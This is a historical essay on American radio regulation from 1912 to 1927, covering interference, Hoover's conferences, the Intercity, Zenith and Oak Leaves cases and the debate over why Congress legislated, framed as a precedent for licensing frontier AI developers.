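# The Radio Act of 1927 as a precedent for licensing frontier AI developers

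## Radio interference and the licensing law of 1912

The Radio Act of 1927 put American broadcasting under a licensing commission. It created the five-member Federal Radio Commission (FRC), which could grant, renew or refuse a station's license by a test of "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over the work in 1934 and still licenses American broadcasters. Some proposals would now have governments license frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The 1927 Act is an obvious precedent because it also required permission to use a new and fast-spreading technology. How good a precedent it is depends a good deal on the purpose of the radio license. That purpose was primarily to control interference, which occurs when one radio signal disrupts reception of another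 on the same or a nearby frequency. Congress had already passed a radio licensing law in 1912, but that law was written for ships and suited broadcasting badly.

### Carrier waves and the whistle

A broadcasting station of the 1920s sent out a steady radio wave, called the carrier, and varied its strength in step with the sound in the studio. The carrier frequency was the number of waves the station sent out each second. Engineers now give it in kilohertz (kHz, thousands of cycles per second), but listeners of the time mostly gave the wavelength in meters. The frequency is the speed of light divided by the wavelength, so 360 meters is about 833 kHz. A receiver picks out the waves near the frequency the listener has tuned it to and turns the changes in their strength back into sound.

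If a receiver is within range of two stations, one at 833.0 kHz and the other at 834.5 kHz, the listener hears a steady 1.5 kHz whistle on top of both programs. The second wave completes 1,500 more cycles each second than the first, so 1,500 times a second their crests line up and the waves reinforce each other. In between, a crest meets a trough and they partly cancel. The receiver turns this rise and fall in strength into sound. Engineers call this a heterodyne, or beat. Its pitch is the difference between the two carrier frequencies, a rule that the magazine Radio Broadcast illustrated with stations at 800 and 801 kHz.

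The whistle from a distant station can ruin a nearer station's program even when the distant station is much too faint for anyone to follow its own. If the nearer station's carrier reaches the receiver with strength $A$ and the distant one's with a much smaller strength $B$, the combined strength is roughly $A + B\cos(2\pi \Delta f\,t)$, where $\Delta f$ is the difference in frequency. The loudness of the whistle therefore depends on $B$, the strength of the distant station's carrier, and the carrier is the strongest part of any such station's signal. *Building the Broadcast Band* (White, 2008), a history of the first decade of American AM radio, gives an estimate from the period that the whistle carried ten times as far as the overlap of the two programs.

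The interference can be prevented by keeping the two carriers within about 0.05 kHz of each other, so that the difference is too low to hear. At 833 kHz that requires an accuracy of six parts in 100,000, which nobody could maintain in 1922. White quotes the manager of WHAS in Louisville, which had the best transmitter available, describing how a government inspector set its wavelength by turning a knob, watching his meter and making a pencil mark on a disk. The manager estimated that this kept the station within five or ten meters of its correct wavelength. At 360 meters, an error of ten meters either way is a swing from about 810 to 855 kHz, while the two stations in the example above are only two-thirds of a meter apart.

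A few years later, the carrier of a 5,000-watt station in Columbus, Ohio, was interfering with WDRC, a station about 500 miles away in New Haven. The remedy, according to Radio Broadcast's 1927–28 volume, was a receiving post five miles out of town, connected by wire to the transmitter. An operator at the post listened for the whistle so that WDRC's carrier could be adjusted until it stopped. This worked as long as the operator paid attention. The whistle practically disappeared from shared channels only when regulators required every station to keep within fifty cycles of its assigned frequency, as *The Effect of Background Noise in Shared Channel Broadcasting* (1934) reported, and even then the programs still interfered with one another. So throughout the period when Congress was deciding what to do about broadcasting, two stations on the same nominal frequency and within reach of the same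 listeners at night would usually spoil each other's reception.

Signals in the medium-wave band, which broadcasting came to occupy, travel much farther at night. They reach a receiver by two routes. The groundwave follows the surface of the earth and fades with distance, equally by day and by night. The skywave is reflected back to earth hundreds of miles away by electrically charged layers high in the atmosphere. By day, a lower layer that exists only while the sun is up absorbs the skywave before it reaches the reflecting layers. After sunset the lower layer disappears, and the skywave reaches receivers far beyond the station's daytime range.

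Hardly anyone noticed skywaves in the crystal-set era, because the sets were too insensitive to pick them up. Vacuum-tube receivers, which were thousands of times more sensitive, came into homes in the early 1920s, and listeners began to hear distant stations in the evening, when they most wanted to listen. A man in Murfreesboro, Tennessee, complained to *Radio News* in February 1923 that the good stations now "all come in together".

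### Ninety-six channels

Davis (1927), in *The Law of Radio Communication*, written while he was solicitor of the Department of Commerce, explained why stations' carrier frequencies needed to be 10 kHz apart. Speech and music contain vibrations of up to about 5,000 a second, so a station broadcasting them produces a signal that extends about 5 kHz above and below its carrier. The signal is therefore about 10 kHz wide, and two stations' signals will overlap if their carriers are closer together than that.

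By the end of 1924 the department had opened to broadcasters the frequencies from 550 to 1500 kHz. That is a span of 950 kHz, or 95 steps of 10 kHz. Since there is a usable frequency at both ends, the number of channels is one more than the number of steps:

$$\frac{1500-550}{10}+1=96$$

Davis counted 95 channels because he divided the band's 950 kHz by 10, which leaves out the last channel. White counts 96, with 53 from 550 to 1070 kHz for the larger stations and 43 from 1080 to 1500 kHz for the smaller. The United States left six of these to Canada under an informal understanding, leaving 90 for American stations.

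From 1923 onwards there were always more than 500 American stations, so each channel had to hold five or six on average. Directional antennas suited to these frequencies were still about a decade away, and White lists only four other ways to limit interference: wide separation, time-sharing, reduced power at night and daytime-only operation. Two stations on opposite coasts could use one frequency at the same time if their power was low enough. Very weak stations, some of only five watts, could be much closer together, though at night listeners at the edges of their range heard a whistle. Stations in the same city could divide the hours, or one of them could sign off at sunset.

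The count of 96 was therefore a hard limit only on how many stations could cover a large part of the country at night without interference. The total number of stations depended on how much range, power and air time each was to have. Physics does little to settle that, since one strong station and twenty weak ones may both be workable uses of a frequency, and somebody has to choose between them. The 10 kHz spacing between channels was based on the receivers then in use. Davis thought the possible channels were "theoretically infinite in number" and the practical limit depended on apparatus, but he held that the law had to go by the apparatus that existed.

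### The Radio Act of 1912

Congress first required radio licenses in 1912, when radio was wireless telegraphy, mostly between ships and the shore. Before then, anyone could transmit at any time on any wavelength, and almost no federal law governed radio apart from a 1910 law that made many passenger ships carry a set. Naval officers complained that amateurs drowned out their traffic and sent them false orders and distress calls. An international convention signed in Berlin in 1906 committed governments to licensing their stations, and the Senate finally accepted it on April 3, 1912, so a licensing law was already coming.

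Twelve days later the *Titanic* sank. Broadband Breakfast's *After the Titanic Sank, Congress Passed America’s First Major Radio Law* recounts how the *Carpathia*, 58 miles away, picked up the distress call because its operator happened to still be awake. The *Californian* was closer, but its only operator had switched off his set. The disaster made the bill urgent, and President Taft signed it on August 13. Its licensing provisions owed more to the treaty and the Navy's complaints than to the sinking.

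The U.S. Congress's *An Act to regulate radio communication* (1912), now called the Radio Act of 1912, required a license for any transmitter used in interstate or foreign commerce or aboard an American ship engaged in such commerce. It also required a license for any transmitter whose signals crossed a state line or interfered with messages from outside the state. Government stations were exempt, as were stations whose signals had no effect beyond their own state. The operator needed a separate license. Transmitting without a station license was punishable by a fine of up to $500 and possible loss of the equipment.

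The Secretary of Commerce and Labor (from 1913, the Secretary of Commerce) issued the licenses. Each was to state the station's owner, location and purpose, the wavelengths authorized "for the prevention of interference," and the hours of work. Congress also wrote nineteen regulations into the Act. Under the first two, a station was to designate its own normal wavelength and could use others as well, so long as all of them stayed out of the band from 600 to 1,600 meters, which was kept mainly for the government. The license terms alone seem to let the Secretary assign every station a frequency and a schedule, but these regulations suggest otherwise. The freedom to change wavelengths suited ships, since an operator who met interference on one could move to another and call again. Congress did confine private stations with no commercial business, chiefly the amateurs, to wavelengths of 200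 meters or less, which engineers then thought nearly useless.

The Act contains almost nothing about refusing a license. It directed the Secretary to grant licenses "upon application therefor", but only to citizens and American companies, and let him revoke them for cause, including repeated violations of the regulations. It gave him no test for choosing between two qualified applicants and no general ground for rejecting one. The eighteenth regulation did bar new commercial shore stations within fifteen nautical miles of certain naval and military stations, so Congress was able to write in grounds for refusal when it wanted them. White thinks the text is ambiguous about whether the Secretary could withhold a license. Broadband Breakfast reads it as requiring him to license every citizen who applied, and two courts and the Justice Department reached the same conclusion between 1923 and 1926.

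The 1912 Act did not mention broadcasting. Its definition of radio communication covered telephony as well as telegraphy, so a station sending out concerts needed a license, but the drafters were thinking of messages with an addressee. The nineteenth regulation made it a crime for anyone who worked at a station or knew of its operation to divulge a message to anyone other than the person to whom it was directed, a rule poorly suited to concerts meant for the public.

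### The first broadcasters

Regular broadcasting began in late 1920, and for a year the stations operated under whatever class of license they held. On December 1, 1921, the department set aside two wavelengths for them: 360 meters for news, concerts and lectures, and 485 meters (about 619 kHz) for crop reports and weather. The choice of 360 meters came from Westinghouse, which made radio sets and ran four of the early stations. Westinghouse had asked for a wavelength for its own stations and apparently expected to have it to itself, but the department assigned it to all broadcasting stations.

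Getting a license was easy. An applicant filled in a mostly technical form, the regional radio inspector looked over the equipment if he thought it necessary, and Washington assigned a call sign and usually issued the license within about three days. White (2026), in *United States Pioneer Broadcast Service Stations*, says the process "amounted to little more than registration". Licenses lasted a year at first, but only three months by the end of January 1922. The number of stations grew from 67 on March 10, 1922 to 378 on June 30, and passed 500 before the end of the year. On March 1, 1923 there were 556, of which 524 had authority to use 360 meters.

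Any station could use the 360-meter wavelength on request, and in the larger cities it soon became badly congested. To use 485 meters, a station first needed written approval from the Weather Bureau or the Bureau of Markets, which limited approvals to two stations per community and controlled the broadcast schedules. By March 1923, 137 stations were using 485 meters and, by White's account, had few problems with interference. This suggests that requiring approval may have limited interference, but the comparison is not a fair test. The 485-meter wavelength had about a quarter as many stations, which sent short bulletins at fixed times and did not compete for the evening audience.

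### License, property right and liability

There is more than one way to deal with a conflict like the one on 360 meters. In the earlier example, the station at 834.5 kHz could be a newcomer across town from the station at 833.0 kHz.

Under a licensing system, an official decides whether a new station may transmit before it goes on the air. The official can refuse the station, assign it another frequency, or limit it to certain hours. Transmitting without a license is an offense even if it disturbs no listener. A license lasts for a limited time and carries conditions, and its holder owns the transmitter but not the frequency. Congress later wrote this limit on ownership into the 1927 Act, which provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof". A licensing system requires an official who has the power to refuse a license and a standard for deciding when to refuse.

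A property right would let the first station on a frequency, within some area, go to court to keep a newcomer off or sell the frequency to the newcomer. No official would compare the merits of the two stations, although someone would have to decide at the start what each owner owned and who got it. Davis did not believe that anyone could own the "ether" through which radio waves supposedly travelled, since nobody had shown that it existed, and he called a wavelength a mere unit of measurement. In his view, the federal government did not own the air either, and did not need to in order to regulate radio, just as it did not need to own a river to control the shipping on it. His argument rules out owning the ether, but it is weaker against a right to transmit without interference in a given place, because that right would be a claim against other people and would not require the ether to exist.

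Under a liability system, a newcomer needs nobody's permission, but anyone it harms can sue, and a court can award damages or order it to stop. Davis started from a similar position. He regarded operating a transmitter as a natural right, limited by regulation and by the ordinary duty not to disturb one's neighbors unduly. But fault is hard to prove. The whistle occurs only when two carriers interfere, so each station can blame the other. The loss is also spread over thousands of listeners, each of whom has missed an evening's music, which is seldom worth a lawsuit, and the offending transmitter may be 500 miles away.

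Under the 1912 Act, the Secretary could hardly refuse a license, and operators faced little criminal liability. Willful or malicious interference could bring a fine of $500, a year in jail, or both, but a station whose frequency shifted when its antenna swung in the wind was not interfering willfully. A license also gave its holder no right to keep others off the wavelength. By the middle of 1922, WJZ, Westinghouse's station in Newark, was sharing 360 meters with nine other licensed stations around New York, and they had to negotiate the hours among themselves. In a few places the talks failed and two stations broadcast at once, drowning each other out. The department normally declined to intervene, so annoyed listeners had to shame the owners into a deal.

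## Hoover's regulation of radio without statutory authority, 1921 to 1926

Herbert Hoover became Secretary of Commerce in March 1921, a few months after regular broadcasting began. On October 24, 1912, the Attorney General had advised the department that the Radio Act of 1912 gave the Secretary no discretion over licenses and no general power to regulate radio. The D.C. Circuit quoted that opinion with approval in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923). Hoover nevertheless assigned wavelengths, divided hours, limited power and eventually refused new licenses, and nearly all stations complied for about five years.

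### The first conference and the Intercity case

Hoover governed largely through four national radio conferences, the first of which opened on February 27, 1922. He chose the first conference's thirteen members, whom W2PA's *Broadcast Boundaries* describes as ostensibly independent of any interest group. Six came from government departments. The others included university engineers, the president of the amateurs' league and Representative Wallace White of Maine, who later wrote much of the radio legislation. None represented a broadcasting company, although the conference sent its draft to interested firms and heard their comments before it finished in April.

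The *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922), printed in the department's monthly Radio Service Bulletin, asked Congress to give the Secretary of Commerce "adequate legal authority" over the building and operation of stations. Most of its other recommendations described how he should use that authority. He should assign each broadcaster a specific wavelength, limit its power and, in congested places, fix its hours. Government stations would have priority, followed by public institutions such as universities, then private owners, and last the stations that sold air time. Once every frequency in a region was in use, the department should grant no more licenses there until it had cause to revoke one. A bill based on the report died in a Senate committee in 1923, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*.

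By then Hoover had already lost a case over refusing a license to the Intercity Radio Company, which sent telegraph messages by radio between New York and other cities. The company had held a series of licenses since January 1920. The last one expired on November 12, 1921, and Hoover refused to renew it. The station was unpopular with listeners. In July 1922 the magazine *Radio Broadcast* complained of the interference it caused and suspected that much of the "radio" traffic of such companies actually went over leased wires.

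Intercity sued and won a writ of mandamus, a court order commanding an official to perform a duty. Hoover appealed to the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia. He argued that he could find no wavelength that Intercity could use without interfering with government and private stations, and that in any case the Act left licensing wholly to his discretion.

The court ruled against Hoover on February 5, 1923. Judges do not use mandamus to control an official's discretion, so the case depended on whether the Act gave him any. The court found that Congress had kept control of radio by writing the regulations into the statute. It also noted that in 1912 the House committee had described licensing as a way of listing the country's stations, much like the system for documenting some 25,000 merchant ships, and that the chairman of the Senate committee had said the Secretary would be under compulsion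 to issue a license to an applicant. The court therefore concluded that granting a license was a "ministerial" duty, one that left no room for choice.

Hoover's difficulty in finding a wavelength did not change this. The Act required each license to state a wavelength, and the court held that naming one was also a duty. His only discretion was in judging which wavelength, within the statute's limits, would cause the least interference. On the court's reading, Congress had expected some interference and had tried only to reduce it. Intercity was therefore entitled to a license even if every wavelength open to it would cause interference. By the same reasoning, no Secretary could refuse an applicant because the band was full.

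Hoover took the case to the Supreme Court, which dismissed it as moot in 1924 because it no longer saw a live dispute to decide. The Court never ruled on the question, so the appeals court's judgment remained the highest authority on the 1912 Act.

### Station classes and voluntary moves

Six weeks after the Intercity decision, Hoover's second conference met in Washington. Ten of its nineteen members came from government bodies, and the rest now included an American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) executive and the radio editor of the Kansas City Star. They resolved that the 1912 Act let the department withhold or rescind a license when interference would result, a power the court had just said Hoover did not have. They based this on the Act's ban on "willful or malicious interference" and on the international radio convention, and hoped a court would agree. According to the Radio Service Bulletin's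 *Recommendations of the National Radio Committee* (1923), the conference wanted every firm and association in radio to be sent the resolution and asked to agree to abide by it.

The conference also recommended spreading broadcasters over a range of wavelengths. In 1922 the department had already opened a second entertainment wavelength, 400 meters, for "class B" stations, which needed more powerful transmitters and could not play phonograph records. Under the new plan, class B stations used 500 to 1,000 watts and could have individual wavelengths between 300 and 545 meters, except around 360. Class A stations used up to 500 watts and were assigned wavelengths between 222 and 300 meters. Stations still on 360 meters became class C. The department would issue no new licenses for that wavelength but promised not to force any station off it.

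This stayed close to what the appeals court had allowed, since Hoover was choosing wavelengths and forcing nobody off the air. It also worked fairly well, with the number of stations on 360 meters falling from 524 in March 1923 to 86 by October 1924. Some of the others had closed, and new stations had started on other wavelengths, so the drop overstates how many owners chose to move. The department forced no one to move, and those who stayed had to put up with the interference.

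The third conference, in October 1924, drew more people from the industry, including David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America and Powel Crosley, a set manufacturer who owned a large station in Cincinnati. Hoover told them that his powers were inadequate and described the meetings as "an experiment in industrial self-government". The second conference had hoped to give every powerful station its own wavelength, but Hoover's figures, in the Department of Commerce's *Recommendations for Regulation of Radio Adopted by the Third National Radio Conference* (1924), show that class B wavelengths were already running short. The 57 class B stations had 44 wavelengths, only 33 of which seemed desirable. Of these stations, 23 had a wavelength to themselves or shared one with a station far enough away for both to operate at once. The other 34 had to divide time, and 21 more class B stations were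 under construction.

The conference recommended widening the band, which relieved the shortage for a while. Some companies also wanted to build "superpower" stations of up to 50,000 watts, when the department's licenses allowed no more than 1,000. Thousands of listeners had written to Hoover, afraid that such stations would drown out local ones and lead to a monopoly. The conference supported a moderate increase in power for ordinary stations, but would accept superpower only as an experiment under strict limits.

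### "No more channels"

About 500 people attended the fourth conference on November 9, 1925, including broadcasters, manufacturers, amateurs, members of Congress and delegates from listeners' associations. Hoover told them that the country had 578 stations and over 175 pending applications for new licenses. The Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926) records his conclusion: "It is a simple physical fact that we have no more channels."

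Hoover was overstating the physical limit. The number of stations that would fit on the 89 wavelengths he counted still depended on their power and hours. In a year, the number of stations with equipment for more than 500 watts had risen from two to 59, which left less room for others. Hoover welcomed the extra power because it gave listeners a clearer signal, and he opposed dividing the hours any further. A good station cost more than $150,000 to build and as much as $100,000 a year to run, whether it was on the air one day a week or seven. He thought that half a dozen full-time stations would serve a city better than eighteen on one-third time. He may well have been right about what was better for listeners, but this was a choice about what kind of broadcasting to have, and it left no room for the applicants.

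Established broadcasters agreed with Hoover about newcomers. The conference resolved that the department should issue no new licenses until the number of stations had fallen. A committee on licensing proposed five-year terms, with preference for the existing holder at renewal. The National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade body, wanted Congress to adopt a test of "convenience and necessity", with "due consideration" for existing stations. Its proposal would have given the Secretary full authority over applications, subject to appeal in the courts. This was more than Hoover had asked for. He said that no single official should decide who got the channels, and that present users should not keep them permanently regardless of their service. The director of WHN in New York proposed that regional committees of station owners advise on license applications, which would have let owners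 judge their future competitors.

A speaker from Kansas State College, representing agricultural colleges and farm interests, asked for definite provision within the band for public educational services. The allocation committee endorsed the request but set aside no channels for these services.

The department stopped issuing licenses because every wavelength was occupied, as Time's *Radio* recounts. The industry now supported Hoover in refusing applicants, but the D.C. court had held in 1923 that he could not refuse them, and the law had not changed since.

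### Why stations complied

In 1924 Hoover praised the industry for following the earlier conferences' recommendations "cheerfully and uncomplainingly". The National Archives' *When New Communications Media Reach Maturity*, a blog post from his presidential library, likewise states that most stations found his assignments reasonable and complied. Both accounts come from interested parties, but the movement away from 360 meters supports them to some extent. So does the department's weak enforcement, since it could have done little if many stations had disobeyed. The third conference reported that the radio inspectors' districts were too large to cover properly.

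Most stations also had little to lose by complying while wavelengths were still available. Owners who accepted Hoover's plan in 1923 usually got a clearer wavelength than the one they gave up. Ignoring it risked interference, heard as a whistle, that would spoil an owner's own program as well as his neighbor's. The license added some pressure because it ran for only three months, and at least one from 1925 stated that the Secretary could change the wavelength or hours whenever he thought it necessary. Few owners had much reason to test that condition in court.

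The larger stations had more to gain than the rest, because they got the class B wavelengths and, after 1925, the refusals protected them from new competitors. Many of them wanted firmer protection. Hoover's memoirs, which Radio Survivor quotes, describe broadcasters of the early 1920s who wanted regulation against interference and also claimed their channels as permanent private property. Hoover resisted that claim, but his policy of refusing newcomers matched the incumbents' interest, so the industry's consent is weak evidence that the policy was good for anyone else.

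A station already on the air had little to gain from suing Hoover, because a victory would free its rivals to move onto its wavelength. Rejected applicants had a better motive, and Intercity had shown them how to sue. But they hardly had time to win a case before a different kind of challenger appeared. Hoover did not announce that the band was full until November 1925, and Intercity had waited fifteen months from the end of its license to its victory on appeal.

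### The Zenith case

The Zenith Radio Corporation, which made radio sets, owned station WJAZ at Mount Prospect, outside Chicago. Its license of September 21, 1925 allowed it to broadcast only from 10 p.m. to midnight on Thursdays, and only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (N.D. Ill. 1926) gives the assigned wavelength as 332.4 meters. This is probably a slip for 322.4 meters, since the schedule attached to the license lists 322.4 and the matching frequency of 930 kHz.

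In December WJAZ began broadcasting outside its allotted two hours and on 329.5 meters, or about 910 kHz, one of the six channels the United States had left to Canada. The government prosecuted Zenith and its president, Eugene McDonald, for operating a transmitter other than "under and in accordance with a license", a crime under section 1 of the 1912 Act. McDonald had sat on committees at the third and fourth conferences, including the committee on legislation only weeks before the broadcasts.

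Zenith admitted it had broadcast on a wavelength and at hours that its license did not authorize. The only question was whether this was a crime, and on April 16, 1926, Judge James Wilkerson held that it was not.

Wilkerson first considered the station's hours. Congress had required the Secretary to issue licenses subject to the regulations in the Act and had given him no power to add others. The only regulation on dividing time, the twelfth, required private shore stations that interfered with nearby naval or military stations to stay silent for the first fifteen minutes of each hour. The Act also said that a license should state a station's hours, but Wilkerson thought this probably referred to the same arrangement. He found the provision at least ambiguous, and held that a court should not read an ambiguous criminal statute in a way that creates an offense.

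The government's reading also raised a constitutional problem. Under that reading, the Secretary could divide an evening between Zenith and General Electric, and Wilkerson asked what rule Congress had given him for doing so. Congress may let an official determine the facts on which a law depends, but it may not delegate lawmaking itself, and the 1912 Act contained no test for preferring one station to another. Wilkerson used this doubt as a reason to read the Act narrowly and did not strike anything down because of it.

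On the remaining issue, Zenith's wavelength, the judge pointed to the fifteenth regulation, which set a 200-meter limit for private stations without commercial radio business unless the Secretary gave special authority in a license. He found that everything Zenith had done came within that prohibition. But Congress had set a separate penalty of $100 for breaking a regulation, much lighter than the first section's penalties for operating without a license. Because a specific penalty in a statute overrides a general one, the government could not prosecute Zenith under the first section.

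Later accounts often describe the ruling as broader than it was. The Museum of Broadcast Communications says the court relied on a regulation that let stations use "other sending wave lengths". Wilkerson quoted that regulation, but his reasoning does not depend on it. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* says he held that the Secretary had no regulatory discretion at all. He did deny that Hoover could make regulations of his own, but he assumed for the sake of argument that the fifteenth regulation was valid and left open whether Zenith might owe the $100.

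### Where the rulings conflicted

The two courts agreed that Congress had given the Secretary no general power to regulate, but they differed over the wavelength named in a license. In the D.C. court's view, Hoover had a duty to choose the wavelength, and his choice set the extent of the station's privilege. That suggests that a station broadcasting on any other wavelength was doing so without a license. Wilkerson's ruling barred the government from prosecuting such a station under the section that required a license.

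The decisions can be reconciled on their facts. The D.C. judges were considering a company that wanted a license, not one that had violated its license terms, and they were not applying the strict rules for criminal statutes. Even so, Hoover could not run a licensing system under both decisions. He had to license every applicant and could assign each station a wavelength, but he could no longer count on a court to enforce the assignment. An appeal would not settle the matter either, because Wilkerson had acquitted the defendants.

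### Donovan's opinion

Hoover's department asked the Attorney General to rule on its authority over radio. *A request for decision on radio law* (1926), a note in the journal of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, attributed the request to confusing court decisions and Congress's failure to pass a radio bill. The note said the central question was whether the department could assign, enforce or deny the use of particular wavelengths.

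Acting Attorney General William Donovan answered on July 8, 1926. According to a federal court's summary of his opinion in *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co.* (1929), the 1912 Act gave the Secretary no authority to assign channels, fix hours of operation, limit power, or issue licenses of limited duration. Donovan went further than Wilkerson on channels and contradicted the D.C. court, which had called the selection of a wavelength the only matter within Hoover's discretion. His opinion also removed the legal basis for the time-sharing Hoover had imposed on stations such as WJAZ, the wattage limits the conferences had debated, and the three-month license, which had brought every station back to the department four times a year.

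Stations still needed licenses, but Hoover had to issue one to every qualified applicant, and a scramble for the better channels followed.

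## The months without regulation and the court-made alternative, 1926

From July 1926 until President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on February 23, 1927, the Department of Commerce could do nothing about a station that moved onto another station's channel. The other station's best option was to sue.

### More stations on the same channels

Hoover had counted 578 stations in November 1925, when he announced that the band was full. Davis gives 671 for January 1, 1927. In its first annual report to Congress, the Federal Radio Commission (1927) put the number it inherited that spring at 732. The net gain was therefore 154 stations, about 61 of them in the first weeks of 1927, perhaps because owners wanted to be on the air before Congress acted. Time later wrote of more than 200 new stations in less than a year, which could also be right if some of the old ones had closed. With 89 channels for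 American stations, the average rose from six or seven stations per channel to eight.

Many owners left the regular channels. When the Radio Act took effect, 129 stations were operating between channels, often only 1 to 5 kHz from the nearest one. A station at 1,003 kHz, for example, would produce a 3 kHz whistle against stations at 1,000 kHz and a 7 kHz whistle against those at 1,010 kHz. The commission estimated that each such station caused interference on three frequencies, its own and the regular ones on either side. It also found 41 American stations on or overlapping the six channels left to Canada. These counts exclude stations that moved from one regular channel to another, so they understate how many changed frequency.

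There is less evidence about transmitter power. Stations were free to raise it, and the commission cut it in a number of its first temporary permits, particularly for transmitters in crowded residential districts.

The evidence on listeners consists mostly of complaints. Time described howling heterodynes and a storm of protest. The court in *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* later found that the disorder had "seriously impaired" the usefulness of radio for a time. Henry Bellows, one of the first commissioners, said in April 1927 that every section of the country was demanding fewer stations. But Bellows was defending his own agency's work, and the court was explaining why Congress had passed the law at issue. Americans also kept buying radios. Davis put sales of radio apparatus at more than $400 million in 1926, up from no more than $1 million in 1921, although a figure for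 the whole year cannot show what happened after July. Reception probably became much worse in crowded cities and on shared channels at night, where it had been poor for years, but the surviving figures do not show how many listeners lost a station they could previously hear.

### The Oak Leaves injunction

The Chicago area had more than forty stations, and the leading lawsuit began there. The *Chicago Tribune* owned station WGN, which had used 302.8 meters (990 kHz) since December 1925. According to Moultry's summary of the case, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, WGN had an audience of more than 500,000, mostly in the city. In 1926 the Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station moved its station, WGES, to a frequency within 50 kHz of WGN's and interfered with WGN's programs. The Tribune sued in the Circuit Court of Cook County and obtained a temporary order against Oak Leaves, which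 asked the court to lift it.

Judge Francis Wilson had no radio precedent to follow, so he looked to older disputes in which two parties claimed the same thing and neither had bought it. According to Davis, who reprinted part of the opinion, Wilson drew on the law of trade names, water rights and electrical interference.

The first merchant to use a name in a market can stop a rival from using it there, even if he did not invent it, but his right extends only as far as his trade. The Tribune's position was similar, since its listeners had learned where on the dial to find WGN. Under the water law of the western states, the first person to divert a stream for a useful purpose may keep taking that amount, with priority over later users.

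The electrical cases were closer to radio. Power lines and street railways had put a loud buzz on nearby telephone lines, and the telephone companies had sued. Most courts favored whichever company was there first, but they disagreed about how far to protect it. An Oregon court required the later company to prevent avoidable interference whatever the cost, but made the earlier one put up with the rest. Pennsylvania's rule required the later company to give way even when the conflict was unavoidable. Davis also cited two contrary cases, from Ohio and Washington.

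In November 1926 Wilson kept the order in force, holding that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". The Tribune had spent money and time building an audience at 990 kHz, while Oak Leaves had only just arrived there and would lose much less by moving. Wilson limited the ruling to the facts of the case, in which Oak Leaves had admitted that the Tribune was first.

The order barred Oak Leaves from any wavelength close enough to WGN's to cause "material interference" with its programs for listeners within 100 miles. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003), a study of the congressional debates on radio, says the judge also ordered a separation of 50 kHz, five times the normal spacing between channels. Davis, who quotes the order, says the judge only hinted at that figure. Davis thought a good receiver could separate stations 10 kHz apart only if their signals were reasonably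 similar in strength, which was often not the case for a listener living near one transmitter.

A general rule requiring 50 kHz between Chicago stations would have been drastic. The broadcast band has room for only 20 stations at that spacing, so at least half of the area's stations would have had to be silent at any moment. The court would have chosen which ones by date of arrival.

### How far the ruling reached

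The order was a temporary injunction from a trial court. It bound only Oak Leaves, and other judges, even in Illinois, could disagree with it. Radio Broadcast's *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927) welcomed the decision as a precedent but noted that it came from a court of limited jurisdiction. Encouraged by the result, WHN in New York hired former mayor John Hylan to sue WRNY for causing a steady whistle on WHN's programs, and the magazine expected many more suits.

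Judge Wilson did not have to decide whether the first user of a frequency could sell its right, or raise its power and so claim a larger area. He also did not have to decide which station came first when several had shared a wavelength under Hoover's plan. Congress could still replace his rule with a federal one.

Davis nevertheless believed that other courts would have followed the ruling. He compared the owner of a new station to a driver who finds every parking space taken and has to go on to the next block. His view is notable because he was the Department of Commerce's own solicitor and dedicated his book to Hoover. By the time he published it, in June 1927, the Radio Act had made the question largely academic.

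### The waiver of December 1926

On December 8, 1926, Coolidge approved a joint resolution, which had the force of law. U.S. Congress' *Limiting the time for which licenses for radio transmission may be granted* (1926) restored the short license, which Donovan had found Hoover lacked authority to impose. Until Congress provided otherwise, broadcasting licenses could run for no more than ninety days and other radio licenses for no more than two years. Applicants for new or renewed licenses also had to sign a waiver of any right "as against the United States" to a wavelength or to the use of the ether. The waiver covered rights based on an earlier license as well as rights based on use, which the Tribune had claimed.

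The resolution gave no one the power to assign frequencies, so it did nothing about the interference. It also did not clearly overrule Wilson. A station that had waived its claims against the government could still argue that it had a better right than the station across town. The waiver kept owners from using such a right to resist Congress or to demand compensation when a federal agency moved them.

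The resolution does not seem to have been a reply to the Oak Leaves decision, although it became law only weeks later. Moss and Fein write that the House and Senate had passed different radio bills and rushed the resolution through because the session was about to end. That description fits the session that closed that summer much better than the one in progress on December 8, which was two days old and ran until March. If that is right, Congress had settled on the waiver before Wilson ruled. Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska had in any case already proposed a bill to make owners disclaim such rights. Asked whether anyone was actually claiming them, he replied that "such claims are contemplated".

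### Why Congress legislated

The Oak Leaves ruling is central to an argument that the economist Thomas Hazlett has made since 1990. In *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90*, an essay for the Act's ninetieth anniversary, he argues that there was no anarchy for Congress to end. Stations held frequencies on a first-come basis, and the Department of Commerce enforced their claims. When the Los Angeles evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson let her station stray from its frequency, the department shut it down, and she returned to that frequency. On this account, Hoover was unhappy because he had so little say over who broadcast and what they said.

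Hazlett concludes in a 1990 article, which Moss and Fein quote, that Hoover let disorder grow to "pressure Congress for action". After losing the Zenith case, Hoover neither appealed nor tried to persuade stations to keep to their frequencies. The Oak Leaves decision then raised the prospect that the courts would end the disorder without him. Congress responded with a law that benefited both established broadcasters and politicians. The broadcasters accepted a public-interest test in return for protection from newcomers, and the politicians gained influence over the stations.

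Hazlett is persuasive about the broadcasters, whose trade association had asked in 1925 for a licensing test that gave weight to existing stations. His account of the years before 1926 is less convincing, because a station gained no protection from being first on 360 meters. Hoover began consistently turning newcomers away only at the end of 1925, and he had no legal authority to do so.

The case against Hoover rests on his inaction. A commentary from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further and describes the Zenith prosecution itself as a friendly arrangement between Hoover and Zenith's president, who both wanted more regulation. But the acquittal had left the government nothing useful to appeal, and an official who accepted Donovan's advice would have acted in much the same way. Hoover wanted a new law and had said so since 1922, so he may well have welcomed the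 pressure on Congress, but that does not show that he created it.

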